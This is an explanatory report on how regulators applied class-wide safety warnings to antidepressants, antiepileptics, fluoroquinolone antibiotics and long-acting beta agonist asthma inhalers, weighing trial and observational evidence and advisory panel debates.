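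Blind classification could not correct for events that the original investigators had failed to record, or had recorded more often in one group. This is a real concern because the trials' depression questionnaires, which asked about suicidal thoughts more systematically, did not show the harm. Scores on that item did not worsen more on the drugs than on placebo. FDA analysts checked whether dropouts could explain the discrepancy and found that they could not.

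### Twenty-four trials of nine drugs

Tarek Hammad of the FDA combined the reclassified events from 24 placebo-controlled trials, which included 4,582 patients. Companies had run 23 of the trials, and the other was TADS, an independent study of fluoxetine in depressed adolescents. Sixteen of the trials were for depression, and the rest were for conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

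Suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about twice as common on the drugs, with a risk ratio of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). For SSRIs used for depression, the ratio was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68). Thomas Laughren, who presented the results for the FDA, said they meant two or three extra cases for every 100 children treated for a short period.

None of the children in the trials died by suicide, but this is only weak evidence that antidepressants don't cause suicides. The FDA's testimony cites estimates of about 400 attempts for every suicide among young males and 4,000 among young females, so trials of this size would probably not include a suicide even if the drugs do cause some. For the same reason, the trials could not show that the drugs increase deaths.

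The results for single drugs were too imprecise to rank them. The risk ratio was 4.97 for venlafaxine (confidence interval 1.09 to 22.72), 2.65 for paroxetine (1.00 to 7.02) and 1.52 for fluoxetine (0.75 to 3.09). Venlafaxine's ratio was more than three times fluoxetine's, but the confidence interval for that comparison runs from about 0.6 to 17. Robert Gibbons, a statistician on the FDA's advisory panel, said that the data for any one drug could reliably detect only a risk ratio of about 4 or more, so they could not support separate statements about each drug.

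The manufacturer's three trials of fluoxetine had found no increase in suicidality. TADS, whose patients were probably more like those doctors treat in practice, found a striking increase. According to Laughren, for every 100 adolescents given fluoxetine in that trial, about 25 more improved and about 7 more became suicidal than on placebo. Without TADS, the panel would probably have mistakenly considered fluoxetine the safe exception.

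Two of the nine drugs, nefazodone and bupropion, had no suicidal events. Bupropion's only trial was in ADHD, where doctors had less reason to ask about suicide. One panel member recalled a rule of thumb that if nobody in a group has an event, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of people in the group. A company that tests its drug in 100 children and sees no suicidal events can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. The FDA was worried about an excess of 2% or 3%.

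### Which drugs to warn about

Two advisory committees met jointly on 13 and 14 September 2004 to decide how far the finding should extend. FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004), the transcript of the second day, shows the members arguing about what "class" meant. Limiting the warning to the drugs with the highest ratios, such as paroxetine and venlafaxine, would have treated differences that might be due to chance as real, and TADS had just shown that a single trial could change the drugs' ranking.

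The data did not support limiting the warning to SSRIs, the usual pharmacological grouping. Venlafaxine and mirtazapine, which are not SSRIs, each had a risk ratio above 1. Bruce Pollock, a psychiatrist on the panel, thought a warning about "SSRIs" would lead busy doctors to infer that those two drugs were safer. He had reason to worry, since Contemporary Pediatrics reported the recommended warning as one about SSRIs, although the committees had recommended it for all antidepressants.

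The broadest option was to include drugs that nobody had presented data on. These were mainly tricyclics and monoamine oxidase inhibitors, which are older than the SSRIs. Laughren knew of at least 12 trials of tricyclics in depressed children, but no company had submitted them to the FDA. Joan Chesney, a paediatrician, asked why the panel should extend its conclusion "to things that we have heard nothing about".

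The main answer was that a warning on the newer drugs alone could send doctors back to tricyclics, which are much more dangerous than SSRIs in overdose. Duloxetine (Cymbalta) was also a concern. It resembles venlafaxine, but it had just reached the market and had no trials in children. Laurel Leslie, another paediatrician, feared that its manufacturer would advertise it as the only drug of its kind without a warning. Philip Wang added that exempting unstudied drugs would reward companies for doing no trials, or for doing small ones that were bound to find nothing. He wanted each company to have to prove that its drug was an exception. By the afternoon these arguments had persuaded Chesney.

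The case for including duloxetine was strong, since its pharmacology gave a reason to expect the harm and its marketing would have made it risky to leave out. The case for including tricyclics was less straightforward. Daniel Pine, a child psychiatrist, pointed out that there were better reasons to keep children off them. Meta-analyses had found that they did not work in childhood depression, and doctors worried about their effects on the heart even at normal doses. A warning on those grounds would have rested on known facts, whereas nobody knew whether tricyclics made children suicidal. On the other hand, a mistaken suicidality warning would do depressed children very little harm, because tricyclics had no proven benefit for them.

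Another psychiatrist, Delbert Robinson, suggested telling families that the unstudied drugs might be more or less risky than the others, and that nobody knew which. That would have been more accurate than a uniform warning. It might also have stopped doctors from treating the absence of a warning on a label as evidence of safety.

Wang's proposed burden of proof is nearly impossible to meet. Suppose a new antidepressant has no effect on suicidality, and 3% of children in its trials have a suicidal event. By the standard formula, the company would need about 190 events to have an 80% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 1.5. That would take about 6,400 children, more than in all 24 of the FDA's trials combined. Gibbons called this a conundrum. Exempting a new drug on weak data would hold it to a lower standard than its rivals, but Wang's rule would in practice make the warning permanent.

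### The votes and the box

The committees voted 27 to 0 that they could not conclude that any antidepressant in the trials was free of the risk. The unanimity was partly due to the wording. Thomas Newman, who voted for the statement, had complained that nobody can ever conclude a drug is free of risk, so the statement meant very little. On the unstudied drugs, the chairman, Wayne Goodman, said he took the answer from the discussion to be yes and saw no need for a separate vote. The Los Angeles Times article *FDA Panels Urge Strong Warnings on Antidepressants* confirms that the panels chose to direct the warning to all antidepressants.

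Lenzer, in *FDA panel urges "black box" warning for antidepressants*, reports that 8 of the panel's 23 voting members opposed the boxed warning. Robert Nelson, a specialist in children's intensive care, had said that he doesn't use a drug when he sees a boxed warning on it. Others worried that depressed children would go untreated. Newman thought a fall in prescribing "would not be that bad", because nobody knew whether the drugs helped most patients.

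Supporters of the boxed warning disagreed about its purpose. Robert Temple of the FDA told the panel that a box is most useful when doctors can do something to prevent the harm, and here they could watch patients closely in the first weeks. Goodman said after the vote that the warning would "raise the threshold" for prescribing, so he intended some fall in prescriptions. Under Temple's view, a large fall would be an unwanted side effect.

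On 15 October 2004 the FDA told companies to put the boxed warning on all antidepressants. Officials had reminded the panel that the agency needs less certainty to warn about a harm than to approve a claim of benefit. Several panel members had wanted the warning to cover uses untested in children, such as migraine. Nelson argued that if the warning mentioned only psychiatric conditions, a doctor might assure patients taking the drugs for other conditions that it did not apply to them.

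### A harm that depends on age

Later trials suggested that the benefits were larger and the risk smaller than the panel had feared. *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues, 2007) pooled 27 trials in children and adolescents. Among patients with depression, 61% improved on a drug and 50% on placebo, compared with 52% and 32% in OCD and 69% and 39% in other anxiety disorders (NEJM Clinician, *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use*). Across all three conditions, the drugs caused about seven extra cases of suicidal thoughts or attempts per 1,000 patients, at most about a third of the FDA's estimate.

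These results still support a warning, but they make it harder to dismiss what patients lose when they are deterred from treatment. Patients with anxiety lose the most, since the drugs helped 30 more of them in every 100. The benefit was smaller in depression, where the evidence of harm was strongest.

In 2007 the FDA extended the boxed warning to young adults under 25, according to The Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007). The evidence came from a much larger analysis of 372 placebo-controlled trials in adults, with about 99,000 participants, which Marc Stone and colleagues at the FDA published in 2009. Among people taking antidepressants for psychiatric conditions, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.62 below the age of 25 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 2.71), 0.79 from 25 to 64 (0.64 to 0.98) and 0.37 at 65 and over (0.18 to 0.76).

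The estimate for young adults is compatible with no effect. However, it is close to the result in children, and the odds ratio fell steadily with age, by about 2.6% for each extra year. The same drugs seem to increase suicidality in adolescents and reduce it in the elderly. The trials therefore suggest that a patient's age predicts the direction of the effect better than the choice of antidepressant does.

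The adult data partly vindicate the panel's refusal to divide antidepressants by chemistry, since they gave no strong reason to do so. But a warning on every antidepressant is also read by doctors treating 70-year-olds, who probably benefit from the drug. The FDA addressed this in its revised boxed warning, which stated that trials had not found an increase in suicidality in adults over 24, that they had found a reduction in those aged 65 and over, and that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

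### Did the warning cost lives?

The first data on prescribing conflicted. At the September 2004 meeting, FDA officials presented figures from the market research firm IMS Health, which suggested that antidepressant prescriptions had risen 7% in the six months after the first public hearing in February. Data from Medco, which manages drug benefits for insurers, showed a fall. Some panel members took the rise as evidence that the milder warnings had failed and that only a stronger one would work.

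Gibbons, who had cautioned the panel against reading too much into small numbers, later became one of the warning's best-known critics. In 2007 he and his colleagues reported that SSRI prescriptions for young people had fallen by about 22% in the United States and the Netherlands after regulators issued warnings. The youth suicide rate rose by 14% in the United States between 2003 and 2004, and by 49% in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2005.

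The timing weakens the American half of this argument. The boxed warning came in October 2004, too late to explain most of that year's suicides, and according to IMS figures, prescriptions were still rising that summer. The Netherlands has so few youth suicides that the rate can jump by chance.

Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) made a more careful attempt, using the records of 11 US health plans. They projected the trends from before the warnings and compared them with what happened afterwards. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection in adolescents, 24% below it in young adults, and 15% below it in older adults, whom the warning did not concern. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% above the projection in adolescents and 34% above it in young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change detectably in any age group.

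The evidence that prescribing fell is convincing, but the poisonings are harder to interpret. Lu's team used them as a stand-in for suicide attempts because the health plans recorded the causes of injuries inconsistently. Catherine Barber and colleagues replied that most suicide attempts do not involve psychiatric drugs and that some poisonings with these drugs are accidents or misuse. They also pointed to national self-harm data, which showed no corresponding increase. If the warning had caused a large rise in suicide attempts, it should have appeared there too.

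Observational studies of treated patients do not settle the question either. Psychiatric Times describes a study by Simon and colleagues of people in a large health plan who received antidepressants. The risk of suicide and attempted suicide was highest in the month before treatment and fell steadily over the next six months, even in patients under 18. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway, so this pattern could, but need not, mean that the drugs work and that any delay is dangerous.

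Stephen Soumerai, a co-author of Lu's study, led a 2024 systematic review in *Health Affairs*. His team kept only studies with relatively strong designs, mainly comparisons of trends before and after the warnings. These studies found fewer depression visits and diagnoses and less treatment, followed by more poisonings and suicides among young people. The reviewers found no sign that doctors had begun to monitor patients more closely, which was Temple's aim for the box. They argued that the FDA should reconsider the warning.

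The results on treatment are impressively consistent. But several of the studies came from members of the review team, and all of them lack a comparable group of young Americans whom the warning did not affect, because it reached the whole country at once amid heavy news coverage. The case that the warning increased suicides depends on assuming that the earlier downward trend would have continued. Many other things could have changed that trend over several years, and US suicide rates were also rising among middle-aged adults.

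The warning therefore probably reduced treatment for depression. It may also have caused more deaths than it prevented, but this is unproven. The breadth of the warning may have contributed to the fall in treatment. The panel had wanted to stop doctors from switching patients to antidepressants that only looked safer. But with a boxed warning on every antidepressant, a worried doctor's main alternatives were psychotherapy, which was hard to find in many places, or no treatment.

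### Antiepileptic drugs: a class warning without a box

In 2008 the FDA faced a similar question about antiepileptic drugs, which doctors also prescribe for bipolar disorder, migraine and pain. It pooled 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 of these drugs. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 0.43% of 27,863 patients on a drug and 0.24% of 16,029 on placebo, an adjusted risk ratio of 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Four patients on the drugs died by suicide and none on placebo.

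The 11 antiepileptic drugs in the analysis work in several ways, so the case for a class effect again depended on pooled results rather than a shared mechanism. FDA officials proposed a boxed warning on the whole class. In July 2008 their advisers agreed that the drugs increased suicidality but voted 14 to 4 against the box, with three abstentions. Some feared a boxed warning would frighten patients into stopping their medicine, which could lead to fatal seizures. In December the FDA required an ordinary warning on all antiepileptic drugs, including ones outside the analysis, and a leaflet for patients.

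The relative risk was almost the same as with antidepressants in children, but the absolute risk was about a tenth as large, at roughly two extra cases per 1,000 patients. The dangers of stopping treatment were also better established. Both were reasons for a less prominent warning, and the advisers could recommend one without deciding which of the drugs were safe.

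## Fluoroquinolone antibiotics and the accumulation of warnings

Fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, carry warnings about many harms, whereas the antidepressant warning concerned only one. Companies withdrew several fluoroquinolones over harms that regulators attributed to the individual drug rather than the whole class. Between 2008 and 2018, the FDA added or strengthened class-wide warnings six times.

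Fluoroquinolones kill bacteria by blocking two enzymes that untangle DNA while a cell copies it. They work against an unusually wide range of bacteria and reach most tissues, and the gut absorbs them so well that a tablet can often replace an injection. Doctors therefore prescribed them for infections ranging from anthrax to sinusitis. A rare but disabling side effect may be acceptable when treating anthrax, but it is much harder to justify when treating sinusitis that would probably clear up on its own.

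### Three drugs removed for their own harms

Abbott launched temafloxacin in the United States in early 1992 and withdrew it that June after about 50 reports of serious reactions, including three deaths. In the most distinctive cases, patients' red blood cells burst and their kidneys often failed.

Pfizer's trovafloxacin damaged the liver. By June 1999, 16 months after its launch, the FDA knew of 14 patients with acute liver failure, six of whom had died, out of about 2.5 million treated. If the normal rate is three cases per million people a year, fewer than one case would be expected among that many patients in the month after treatment. The FDA limited the drug to dangerous infections treated in hospitals and nursing homes, and European regulators suspended it.

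Regulators did not extend warnings about either harm to ciprofloxacin, which doctors had used since the 1980s without seeing similar harm on this scale. Temafloxacin and trovafloxacin share a chemical side group that ciprofloxacin lacks, but this side group may not define a smaller class with shared risks, because tosufloxacin, an antibiotic sold in Japan, also has it and has not become known for either harm.

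Gatifloxacin disturbed blood sugar, but such disturbances are common enough in older people that case reports alone could not show the drug was the cause. In 2006 Laura Park-Wyllie and colleagues compared antibiotics in Ontario patients aged 66 and over. The odds of hospital treatment for low blood sugar were 4.3 times as high after gatifloxacin as after a macrolide, another type of antibiotic (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.3). The odds for high blood sugar were 16.7 times as high. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped selling the tablets and injections that year, but the eye drops stayed on the market.

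The same study found a smaller increase in low blood sugar with levofloxacin (odds ratio 1.5, 1.2 to 2.0) and none with ciprofloxacin or moxifloxacin. In July 2018 the FDA nevertheless strengthened the low blood sugar warning on every fluoroquinolone taken by mouth or injection, citing 67 reports of life-threatening coma, 13 of them fatal. Gatifloxacin was therefore an extreme case of a harm that at least one relative shared. Withdrawing only gatifloxacin was reasonable, but it did not show that the other drugs were free of the problem.

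### Tendon rupture

The first boxed warning for the whole class was about tendon injury. In July 2008 the FDA told the makers of seven fluoroquinolones to add it (American Medical News, 2008). The labels already carried ordinary warnings about tendon injury, but the agency was still receiving many reports. The boxed warning covered tablets, capsules and injections but not eye drops, according to *FDA adds “black box” warning label to fluoroquinolone antibiotics* (Tanne, 2008). Excluding eye drops makes sense, since very little of the drug in them reaches the tendons.

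The evidence linking fluoroquinolones to tendon injury came from formal research as well as spontaneous reports. In 2003 Paul van der Linden and colleagues compared 1,367 British patients who had ruptured an Achilles tendon with a large control group. The odds of rupture were 4.3 times as high in people currently taking a quinolone, the broader chemical family that includes fluoroquinolones (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.8), and 20.4 times as high in those aged 80 or over. The Medical Letter (2008) put the incidence of all tendon injuries linked to the drugs at 0.14% to 0.4%. Kidney, heart and lung transplants and steroid treatment also raise the risk, according to I.M. Matters' *Warnings on fluoroquinolones, antipsychotics, becaplermin* (2008).

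The usual explanation is that fluoroquinolones activate enzymes that break down collagen, the protein that gives tendons their strength. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Fluoroquinolones on Aortic Aneurysm or Dissection Processes*, add that the drugs bind iron, which the body needs to make strong collagen. These off-target effects are unrelated to killing bacteria, but all fluoroquinolones have the same metal-binding part of the molecule, which gives some reason to expect the same harm from each of them.

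The size of the risk may still differ between drugs. In the British study, among patients aged 60 or over, the odds ratio was 28.4 for ofloxacin (7.0 to 115.3) and 3.6 for ciprofloxacin (1.4 to 9.1). Ofloxacin was probably worse, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show by how much. Ofloxacin is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, one of which is levofloxacin, so a high risk with ofloxacin would be a reason to worry about levofloxacin too.

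In their computer analysis of medical articles, Winnenburg and colleagues found a tendon signal for 8 of 14 fluoroquinolones. The lack of a signal for the other six doesn't show that they are safe for tendons, because researchers may not have examined them. A class warning was well founded, but one that also described the differences between the drugs would have been more useful to a doctor choosing a drug for an 80-year-old on steroids.

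### From a list of harms to a limit on use

In February 2011 the FDA expanded the boxed warning on fluoroquinolones to include that they can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. In August 2013 it required labels to describe nerve damage that may be permanent, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Updates Safety Label Warnings for Fluoroquinolones Again* (2016).

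Some patients had several of these problems at once. For an advisory meeting in November 2015, FDA staff searched their reports for previously healthy people who had taken a fluoroquinolone for a minor infection and then developed disabling effects in at least two body systems that lasted 30 days or more. They found 178 cases. This is a small number for drugs with tens of millions of prescriptions a year, but nobody knows what fraction of such cases doctors and patients report.

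The advisers voted by large majorities that the risks outweighed the benefits in three common infections, namely acute bacterial sinusitis, flare-ups of chronic bronchitis and uncomplicated urinary infections. In 2016 the FDA told doctors to reserve fluoroquinolones in these infections for patients with no other option (I.M. Matters, 2016). The agency still considered the drugs worth their risks in pneumonia, plague and anthrax.

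Telling doctors when to avoid fluoroquinolones was better than adding another side effect to the list. It also did not require regulators to rank the drugs by risk. If a patient with sinusitis can take another antibiotic or none, even a small chance of lasting disability is a good reason to avoid every fluoroquinolone, so restricting one of them unnecessarily does little harm.

### The aorta

The aorta, the body's largest artery, also depends on collagen. Its wall can bulge (an aneurysm) or tear along its layers (a dissection), and either can be fatal. If fluoroquinolones weaken tendons by breaking down collagen, they might weaken the aorta in the same way. Björn Pasternak, who led a Swedish study of the aortic risk, said the same enzymes may explain both harms (Karolinska Institutet, 2018). Experiments in mice support the idea.

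Several observational studies found the expected association between fluoroquinolones and aortic aneurysm. In 2015 Nick Daneman and colleagues followed about 1.7 million people in Ontario from the age of 65. During fluoroquinolone use, the adjusted hazard ratio was 2.40 for tendon rupture and 2.24 for aortic aneurysm, compared with periods without these drugs. A Taiwanese team led by C. C. Lee studied 1,213 patients with an aortic aneurysm or dissection. Their odds of having taken a fluoroquinolone were 2.71 times as high in the 60 days before the aneurysm or dissection as in an earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 6.46). Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as smoking, but a patient may have had an infection in only one of the two periods.

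Pasternak, Inghammar and Svanström (2018), in *Fluoroquinolone use and risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection*, made a fairer comparison by matching 360,088 courses of fluoroquinolones with the same number of courses of amoxicillin, another antibiotic. Over 60 days, the hazard ratio for aortic aneurysm or dissection was 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.46), with 82 extra cases per million fluoroquinolone courses. The increase was in aneurysms, and the hazard ratio for dissections alone was 0.93.

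In December 2018 the FDA warned doctors about the risk fluoroquinolones pose to the aorta. CIDRAP's *Study links fluoroquinolones to higher risk of aneurysm* (2021) quotes the agency on patients who have an aneurysm or are known to be at risk of one: "we do not believe the benefits outweigh this risk". The agency put the normal rate at 9 aneurysms per 100,000 people a year in the general population and up to 300 per 100,000 in those at highest risk. If a fluoroquinolone doubles the rate for 60 days, it causes one extra case in about 68,000 courses in the general population and one in about 2,000 in the highest-risk group. Even if the association is causal, the warning matters mainly to a minority of patients.

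Published estimates of the absolute risk depend on how long the increased risk is assumed to last. *The association between fluoroquinolones and aortic dissection and aortic aneurysms*, a 2021 meta-analysis, calculates one extra case for every 7,246 patients treated, applying the increased risk to a whole year. If the increased risk lasts only 60 days, there is one extra case for about every 44,000 patients.

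### The drug or the infection?

People take antibiotics because they are ill, and the illness may itself harm the aorta. This is confounding by indication: the reason for the treatment, rather than the treatment, causes some or all of the difference. Suppose that severe infections triple the risk of an aneurysm, and that half of patients on fluoroquinolones have a severe infection but only a fifth of those on amoxicillin do. Even if both drugs are harmless, the ratio of the two rates will be

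(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.0 / 1.4 ≈ 1.43.

Two studies in 2020 tested this explanation. Dong, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Infections and Use of Fluoroquinolones*, compared 28,948 Taiwanese patients who had an aneurysm or dissection with ten times as many controls. The odds of aneurysm or dissection were 1.73 times as high after a recent infection of a kind treated with fluoroquinolones, and 3.16 times as high after blood poisoning. Among patients with these infections, the odds were about the same with fluoroquinolones as with penicillins combined with a second ingredient (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.24).

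Gopalakrishnan, Bykov and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Fluoroquinolones With the Risk of Aortic Aneurysm or Aortic Dissection*, studied American patients with pneumonia and urinary infections separately. The hazard ratio for aortic aneurysm or dissection with fluoroquinolones was 2.57 in pneumonia, compared with azithromycin, a macrolide, and 0.99 in urinary infections, compared with trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. A drug that weakens the aorta would probably not do so only in people with pneumonia. Patients with worse pneumonia may get more chest scans, which reveal aneurysms they already had. In a comparison with amoxicillin, the ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.13 when the researchers included only patients whose aorta had been scanned before treatment.

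*Risk of aortic aneurysm or dissection following use of fluoroquinolones* (Janetzki, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, drew on 14 databases in five countries. It included only patients treated for urinary infections outside hospital, so that they would be similarly ill. The researchers checked for hidden bias using 50 outcomes that the antibiotics should not affect, and excluded databases that failed their tests. The hazard ratio for fluoroquinolones was 0.91 compared with trimethoprim, alone or with sulfamethoxazole, and 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) compared with cephalosporins.

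These results rule out a doubling of risk in such patients but not a 20% increase, and they don't apply directly to people with pneumonia. Three authors worked for Johnson & Johnson, which had sold levofloxacin, although the study was publicly funded. In a secondary result, the rate of dissection was 37% lower on fluoroquinolones than on cephalosporins. This is implausible as a real benefit and may mean that some bias remained, this time in the drugs' favour.

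Two months later, a German team that included researchers at the national drug regulator published contrary findings in *Fluoroquinolones and the risk of aortic aneurysm or dissection* (Wicherski, Peltner and colleagues, 2025). The team used insurance records to compare fluoroquinolones with seven groups of antibiotics.

| Comparison antibiotics | Hazard ratio for fluoroquinolones | 95% confidence interval |
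|---|---|---|
| tetracyclines | 1.86 | 1.54 to 2.24 |
| lincosamides | 1.74 | 1.43 to 2.11 |
| macrolides | 1.52 | 1.33 to 1.74 |
| extended-spectrum penicillins | 1.45 | 1.28 to 1.65 |
| cephalosporins | 1.23 | 1.10 to 1.37 |
| trimethoprim with a sulfonamide | 0.91 | 0.72 to 1.15 |
| penicillins with a second ingredient | 0.90 | 0.76 to 1.06 |

The risk also rose with the amount dispensed, as expected if the drugs cause the harm. But sicker patients may get larger amounts, and the records did not include the reason for each prescription. The variation in the table is another reason to doubt that the drugs are the cause. If fluoroquinolones raised the risk by half, they should look worse than every harmless alternative, unless the two antibiotic groups at the bottom of the table also damage the aorta. Differences between the patients would explain the variation more simply.

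The German study found the highest risk with moxifloxacin, at 2.13 times the rate for macrolides (1.64 to 2.77). This does not show that moxifloxacin is the most dangerous fluoroquinolone, because doctors use it largely for lung infections, where the aortic association has been strongest. Too little of the drug reaches the urine to treat urinary infections. An earlier American study with the same basic design found a ratio of 0.94 for moxifloxacin (0.64 to 1.38).

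More data of the same kind will not settle the dispute. Researchers urged caution in all adults after an American study of 47.6 million antibiotic courses, whose design Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study examines fluoroquinolone use with risk of development of aortic aneurysm* describes. A sample of that size makes the confidence interval very narrow but does not remove confounding. The meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues pools 13 studies and reports a relative risk of 3.53 within 60 days. Four of those studies compared fluoroquinolones with no fluoroquinolone instead of with a specific alternative, and the pooled figure is higher than the results of Pasternak and Lee, which it includes. The aortic warning remains a sensible precaution for someone with a known aneurysm, but it is much less well supported than the tendon warning as a statement about fluoroquinolones in general.

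### Europe's restrictions and Britain's last resort

The EU examined the long-lasting side effects in a referral that began in 2017. The PRAC made its recommendation in October 2018, and binding decisions were issued by March 2019. These decisions suspended four older quinolones, including nalidixic acid, which doctors used mainly for urinary infections. Fluoroquinolones stayed on sale, but doctors were no longer to prescribe them for infections likely to clear up on their own or to prevent travellers' diarrhoea. Doctors were to use fluoroquinolones for mild and moderate infections only if the usual antibiotics were unsuitable.

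A later study for the EMA, covering prescribing in six European countries from 2016 to 2021, found that the restrictions had only a modest effect and that doctors were probably still prescribing the drugs outside the permitted uses. Janetzki and colleagues note that prescribing outside hospitals fell after the safety warnings in some settings but not in others. Even where it fell, the warnings may not fully explain the decline, because health services were discouraging fluoroquinolones at the same time to slow antibiotic resistance.

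The UK had introduced similar limits in 2019 and found them insufficient. In January 2024 the MHRA restricted fluoroquinolones, even for serious infections, to cases in which other recommended antibiotics are inappropriate because of resistance, side effects, a contraindication or failed treatment. MHRA's *Fluoroquinolone antibiotics* (2024) estimates that at least 1 to 10 in every 10,000 patients have disabling and potentially lasting reactions. These have occurred at all ages and in people without known risk factors, so doctors can't prevent them just by avoiding the drugs in the elderly. The findings on the aorta do little to weaken the UK decision, which was based on these other harms.

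### Too many warnings to read?

By 2024, British doctors had received separate alerts linking fluoroquinolones to leaking heart valves, lasting disability and suicidal thoughts, in addition to older advice about risks to tendons and the aorta. Each alert may be justified by itself, but a doctor with a few minutes to choose an antibiotic has to divide their attention among them.

Drug labels in general have become very long. In 2011 Jon Duke and colleagues counted the side effects listed on 5,602 US labels and found an average of about 70 per label and a maximum of 525. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was not always a mistake. Neither study tested whether adding a warning to a label makes doctors overlook the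 ones already there.

The history of fluoroquinolones fits that concern but doesn't prove it. The FDA added the boxed warning about tendon injuries because earlier warnings had not stopped them, and the MHRA tightened its limits because the previous ones had not worked well enough. But in both cases, doctors may have read the warning and judged the drug worth the risk. Some of the lasting reactions reported in the UK followed prescriptions for minor infections or non-bacterial conditions, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Those patients needed their doctors to follow the existing advice, and a longer list of possible harms would have done little for them.

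## Asthma inhalers: the class warning on long-acting beta agonists and its removal

The danger of long-acting beta agonists (LABAs), a group of inhaled asthma drugs, seems to depend on whether the patient also takes a corticosteroid. Starting in 2003, the FDA put boxed warnings on LABAs, including inhalers that combine one with a corticosteroid. In 2017, after trials in more than 41,000 patients, it removed the warning from the combination inhalers.

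In asthma, the airways narrow because the muscle around them tightens and their lining becomes inflamed and swollen. Beta agonists relax the muscle by activating the same receptors as adrenaline. Short-acting ones, such as salbutamol (albuterol in the United States), relieve an attack within minutes and wear off after a few hours. The long-acting beta agonists (LABAs) salmeterol and formoterol work for about 12 hours, so patients take them twice a day. Inhaled corticosteroids reduce the inflammation slowly, so patients may not notice much difference from one dose to the next.

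A LABA could therefore hide worsening disease. Patients who breathe easily may stop taking the steroid, and the inflammation then builds up until an attack overwhelms the LABA. The review *Beta-Adrenergic Agonists* describes this danger and a second one, tolerance. Regular use of a LABA can make the airways respond less to beta agonists, including the one in a patient's emergency inhaler, and a steroid may not fully restore the response. Both effects would be on-target and shared by all LABAs. A combination inhaler should prevent the harm if the main problem is masked inflammation, but it might still be dangerous if the main problem is tolerance.

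Regulators had reason to suspect salmeterol. *The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) describes how asthma deaths rose in the 1960s in countries that sold a high-dose isoprenaline inhaler, and how researchers linked another rise in the 1970s to fenoterol. Both drugs are short-acting relatives of salmeterol. Researchers eventually attributed these deaths to overuse by patients with poorly controlled asthma. In the 1990s a British trial with more than 25,000 patients found about three times as many asthma deaths on salmeterol as on regular salbutamol, though chance could explain the difference.

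### SMART

GlaxoSmithKline, which made salmeterol, began a larger American trial, SMART, in 1996. Patients saw a study doctor once, took home a 28-week supply of salmeterol or placebo inhalers, and continued their usual asthma medicines. Staff telephoned them every four weeks. The company first planned to enroll 30,000 patients, then raised the target to 60,000 because serious events were half as common as expected. It stopped the trial in 2003 after enrolling 26,355 patients, citing the results in African Americans and difficulty in recruiting. The results had not met the trial's criteria for stopping early.

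SMART gave good evidence that salmeterol could be dangerous, but a poor estimate of how large the risk was. Thirteen of the 13,176 patients on salmeterol died of asthma, compared with 3 of the 13,179 on placebo. The relative risk was 4.37 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 15.34), or about one extra death for every 1,300 patients treated for 28 weeks. The main outcome, which combined all respiratory deaths with life-threatening episodes, occurred in 50 patients on salmeterol and 36 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. When deaths from the following six months were included, there were 15 asthma deaths on salmeterol and 6 on placebo, and the difference was no longer significant.

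The main outcome suggested that the danger was largely confined to African Americans, who had 20 events on salmeterol and 5 on placebo, compared with 29 and 28 in white patients. But the relative risk of asthma death was high in both groups (7 deaths on salmeterol and 1 on placebo among African Americans, 6 and 1 among white patients), though with so few deaths neither figure is reliable. African Americans also had more severe asthma at the start and were less likely to be using an inhaled steroid (38%, compared with 49% of white patients).

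Steroid use seemed to matter more. Among patients who reported using an inhaled steroid at the start, there were 4 asthma deaths on salmeterol and 3 on placebo. Among the others, there were 9 on salmeterol and none on placebo. This pattern is consistent with steroids preventing the harm, but the investigators had not assigned steroids at random, so patients who used them may have differed in other ways. The trial also did not require anyone to keep taking a steroid. Even if steroids made no difference, there was about a 1 in 16 chance that all three placebo deaths would fall among the steroid users. For steroid users, the confidence interval ran from a 70% reduction in asthma deaths to a sixfold increase, so SMART could not show that the combination inhalers were safe.

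### From salmeterol to every LABA inhaler

In 2003 the FDA added a boxed warning to GlaxoSmithKline's Serevent, which contains salmeterol alone, and Advair, which combines salmeterol with the steroid fluticasone. It later extended the warning to formoterol. Symbicort, which combines formoterol with the steroid budesonide, also carried the box. In *The controversy over long-acting beta agonists*, Lang (2006) attributes the boxes on Serevent, Advair and the formoterol inhaler Foradil to the SMART trial, although SMART had not tested formoterol. Formoterol's own trials had provided some direct evidence, since patients on high doses suffered more serious attacks.

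Evidence about combining LABAs with steroids remained contradictory. A 2006 meta-analysis of 19 placebo-controlled trials, summarized by NEJM Clinician, found that LABAs raised the odds of hospital admission for asthma to 2.6 times those on placebo. The result was similar in trials where most patients also used a steroid. The FDA's later meta-analysis found no increase in serious events when the trial supplied both drugs, but the agency thought there were too few such patients to be sure. In some of the other trials, patients who were supposed to be using a steroid may have stopped.

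Three FDA advisory committees debated the drugs together in December 2008. A majority of members thought the risks of the single-drug inhalers outweighed their benefits in asthma, but almost all supported the combination inhalers for adults. The FDA considered removing asthma from the approved uses of some LABAs but decided against it.

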